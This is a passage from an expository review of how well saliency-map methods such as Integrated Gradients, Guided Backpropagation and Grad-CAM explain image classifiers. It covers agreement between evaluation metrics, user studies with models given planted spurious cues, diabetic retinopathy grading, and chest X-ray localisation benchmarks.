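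### How far the measures agree

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether different measures give consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and computed maps for all 10,000 test images with the plain gradient, gradient times input, two other saliency methods and an edge detector. They did not test Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

Changing the order in which pixels were removed reversed the ranking of the methods. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input or SHAP performed best, depending on whether the test replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, a good map should leave the score unchanged for as long as possible. The edge detector was among the best on this test, and gradient times input was last.

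Signs were again partly responsible. The lowest-ranked pixels in a signed map are the ones that count against the label, so removing them should raise the network's confidence in it. But that confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so removing the pixels could do little except lower it. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, the signed methods did better than random.

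The ranking of methods also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the consistency of the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. People who use this statistic often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. An average over thousands of images is therefore little help in deciding which method to trust for the next one.

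They also correlated the two deletion scores across images for each method. A good map should produce a large drop when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a small drop when the lowest-ranked ones are, so the correlation should be negative if both scores reflect the quality of the map. It was positive for every method, and 0.77 for SHAP. This is probably because the network's prediction changes easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed. Much of the variation in these scores would then come from the photograph and the network rather than the map.

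These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such measures can be unreliable. The filling method of Rong and colleagues later removed much, but not all, of the conflict between the two orders on CIFAR-10. They suggest that complete agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding important ones.

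### Combining tests

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This helps only if the measures have different weaknesses. ROAR and ROAD both favour maps that highlight broad patches, and so do localisation tests when the object is large. If a smooth map scores best on all three, the same advantage may explain every result. An equally smooth control, such as the same method's map for a different photograph, would be a fairer comparison than a random map of single pixels, which would not reveal the problem.

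A combination of tests can support the narrower claim that a network's decision depends on a particular region. Suppose a map marks the snow in a photograph of a wolf. A researcher could replace the marked snow with the average colour, a blurred copy and realistic grass, then make the same changes to other regions of the same size and shape. If the wolf score falls sharply with every replacement of the marked snow, but not when other regions change, the drop is unlikely to be caused by the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. The researcher could also add snow to photographs of huskies and check whether the wolf score rises. These tests measure the network's behaviour directly, so their results hold even if the map that suggested the region was unreliable. They do not confirm the map's ranking of individual pixels within the snow.

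A negative result is harder to interpret. If an image has two patches of snow and either is enough for the label "wolf", replacing just one doesn't change the label, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone. The model's dependence on snow shows up only when both are replaced. With 20 regions there are more than a million combinations, so experimenters usually have to decide in advance which ones to test.

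## Do the maps help people find faults in a model?

Automatic scores can't show whether saliency maps are useful to people. Researchers can test this directly by building a model with a known fault, showing people its maps, and asking whether they would use the model. In medicine, they can also measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with the maps than without them.

### Models with planted faults

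Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could distinguish empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. The maps did reflect this fault. On the structural similarity index, Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62 and Guided Backpropagation 0.58, while random noise scored almost zero.

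Every method scored at least 0.78 on a second, more lenient comparison. This is weaker evidence because the comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without an animal, so it partly compared each method with itself. VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, but scored only 0.08 on the stricter comparison.

Other faults changed the maps less. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared the trained network's maps for these images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is unsurprising, because a network can learn to label a particular dog as a bird and still use the dog's pixels to do so.

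They also made saliency maps for pictures of clothes using a network trained only on handwritten digits. Its Integrated Gradients maps had a structural similarity of 0.69 to those of a network trained on clothes, although the rank correlation was about zero. Someone looking at the maps could easily miss that the network had not been trained on clothes.

For the user study, 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells classifiers of animals. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and one kind of map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are some of the median ratings:

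| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the model that relied on the background got the same median rating as the sound one. The other two maps did better, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they still did not firmly reject the model.

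The participants did firmly reject models with other faults, such as wrong training labels or a top layer with random weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without a map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may depend less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. The study compared the maps only with one another, so it does not show whether people with a map did better than people without one.

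### A cue that nobody suspects

In the bird and dog experiment, anyone who knows what a dog looks like can see that the background should not matter. A cue that nobody has thought of is harder to find. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and an engineer who receives the model without knowing about the tag.

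They recreated this situation with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a tag reading "MGH" to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other models learned a different cue, either a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model used its cue, they added the cue to images the model had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

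The table shows three structural similarity scores for models trained with the tag. The first two columns compare maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the faulty model's maps of untagged images with the sound model's.

| Images and method | Faulty model, tagged | Sound model, tagged | Faulty against sound, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
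| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Knees, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Both methods highlight the tag when the model uses it, Guided Backpropagation most clearly, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. For Integrated Gradients on the dog photographs, the two cases differ by only 0.02. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, even for someone who already suspects so, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

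The last column covers the engineer's situation, in which she has no tagged image or doesn't think to choose one. The two models' Guided Backpropagation maps look alike. Their Integrated Gradients maps differ, but maps from two sound networks trained separately can also differ, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a fault. The engineer also has only one model, so she can't make the comparison.

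The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even when the researchers knew about it. A map can show that a network responds to the background, but the map looks the same whether the network uses the background's blur, its colour or the objects in it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges *Post hoc Explanations* with the more hopeful view that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a way to measure this for every type of explanation.

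Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The first alternative, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as a tag. The second lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were:

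| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned about possible cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point lower than those who saw only predictions. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. People who saw the maps after a warning gave the same median ratings, so the warning did not lead them to reject the faulty model either.

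Only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. TCAV scores the suspected cue directly, whereas someone reading a map has to judge whether a patch is bright enough to matter. No participants saw Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation maps, so the study's ratings don't apply directly to those methods.

### Eye doctors with and without maps

A map could also help a doctor decide whether to accept a model's diagnosis. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues asked ten ophthalmologists to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in 1,796 photographs of the retina from 1,612 patients. The doctors worked without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients map. The table shows how often they correctly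 identified moderate or worse disease (sensitivity) and how often they correctly ruled it out (specificity).

| Assistance | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. Suppose doctors screen 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have moderate or worse disease. At these rates, doctors who saw the map as well as the grades would find about two more of the 200 but raise about five more false alarms. These differences may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap.

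When the doctors had to choose the exact grade on a five-grade scale, seeing the model's grades and maps together made them more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), another summary of the study, reports the accuracy for diseased eyes, though it counts nine doctors and 1,804 images. The doctors chose the correct grade for 47.5% of these eyes without help, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with the grades and maps, each with a margin of about 5.5 points. The model alone was correct for 57.5%.

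With maps, the doctors' average was higher than the model's, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. The maps helped most when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, when the photograph was poor, and when advanced disease came with signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. Once a map has directed a doctor to such a scar, she can see it in the photograph herself without knowing whether the map correctly describes the network.

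A healthy eye has no signs of disease, but its map still has a brightest spot, which may stand out more if the software scales each map separately. A doctor could mistake that harmless spot for disease, which might explain why accuracy fell for healthy eyes. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) presented the study as evidence that predictions and heatmaps improve accuracy. They did not mention the loss on healthy eyes, and the doctors in both of their examples had seen the grades without the heatmaps.

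The doctors also became more confident and took longer over each image with either kind of help. The extra time shrank with practice, most of all with the maps. Greater confidence is useful only if the model's reasons are sound. In 2025, Biswas, Khan and colleagues noted in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that nobody had investigated whether such networks use the same criteria as human specialists.

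### Chest X-rays

Hospitals and software companies often use saliency maps to point out disease on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight kinds of map with regions marked by annotators. They used 246 X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 601 showing pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when pixels inside the marked region have higher saliency values than those outside it.

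| Ranking of pixels | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the lowest-scoring map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all the training annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the highest-scoring map | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average of the annotations is the same picture for every patient and shows only where the disease usually appears. For collapsed lungs, Integrated Gradients did significantly worse than this fixed picture, while Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM did about as well. For pneumonia, only XRAI did better than it. On the pneumonia X-rays, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation maps were no better at finding the disease when the network was trained than when its weights were random, while Grad-CAM maps improved with training.

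Arun and colleagues then trained a second network of the same design on the same images. Integrated Gradients maps from the two networks had a structural similarity below 0.5 on both diseases. So a difference between two models' maps, as in the tagged X-rays above, is not in itself a sign of a fault.

Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the disease if doctors want to know its location. That is sensible, but such a network can't show why a separate classifier made its decision. Their own example is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which lies mostly outside the marked region. If a classifier relies on the tube, a map that highlights it reveals a serious fault but scores low in this comparison.

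*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with human experts on ten kinds of finding in 668 test X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, even though the researchers had smoothed the Integrated Gradients maps over windows of 100 pixels before measuring overlap. They did not test Guided Backpropagation.

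On average, Grad-CAM's overlap score was still about 27% worse than the second group of radiologists'. It scored higher than they did on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, but 76% worse on lung lesions. It did badly when findings were small, elongated or irregular, which is consistent with its coarse grid. Pixel-level maps can in principle show such details, but neither X-ray study found that this gave Integrated Gradients an advantage.

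One of the worst results was for medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. The classifier was excellent at detecting them, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The classifier may have used something else in the image, or the map may have been wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that a user who blames the classifier in such a case could reject a good model because the map was wrong.

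### Predicting what a classifier will do

Finding a fault often means predicting where the model will go wrong next. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people understand a model in three realistic scenarios, with 1,150 participants. Each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios, so a good result in one task is little reason to expect the same method to help in another.

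A map also has to be more useful than simpler kinds of help. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) studied this with a large group of users and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Adebayo and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

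### When a map exposes a real fault

The clearest success for Integrated Gradients involved molecules rather than photographs. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular target, such as a protein, from descriptions of each atom and each pair of atoms. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had exactly the same attribution despite being bonded to different neighbours. When they examined the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically to the prediction.

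This worked because the researchers had a precise expectation, based on chemistry, that atoms with different neighbours should get different attributions. They could see that the numbers were equal without judging how bright a patch was. The equal numbers were also a dependable clue, because symmetry preservation, one of the axioms, requires equal attributions for matching inputs that the network treats as interchangeable. The researchers could then confirm the fault in the network's design. People rarely have such exact expectations for a photograph, because nobody knows what attribution a particular pixel of a dog should get.

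A rougher expectation of what the map should show can be enough when the fault concerns a large, visible area. In the bird and dog experiment, people could see that the maps marked the background because they knew where the animal was. That knowledge doesn't help them detect a wrong training label, which has no location in the image, or blur, since a blurred area may be bright in the map for other reasons.

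Maps are more helpful for finding a small, sharply bounded cue, such as a hospital tag, when users already suspect it. They can then choose images that contain the tag and compute maps for the class they think it predicts, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. Since the maps of a sound model may highlight the tag too, users still have to remove it and check whether the prediction changes. The maps therefore mainly help users notice the tag as something to test, and only if one of the displayed images contains it.

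The retinopathy maps also gave doctors extra help with small details, but those doctors were looking for disease, not for faults in the model. They could judge a laser scar from the photograph, whereas an engineer who finds a bright hospital tag can't tell by looking at it whether the model depends on it. How people intend to use a map also matters. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a way to justify their decisions, and someone looking for a justification is less likely to notice evidence against the model.

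Planted faults probably make the task easier than it is in practice. The faulty models from 2022 changed their predicted class more than 85% of the time when the cue appeared, whereas a real model may rely on a cue only slightly, or on several at once. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not apply in real situations, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models to make the tests more realistic.
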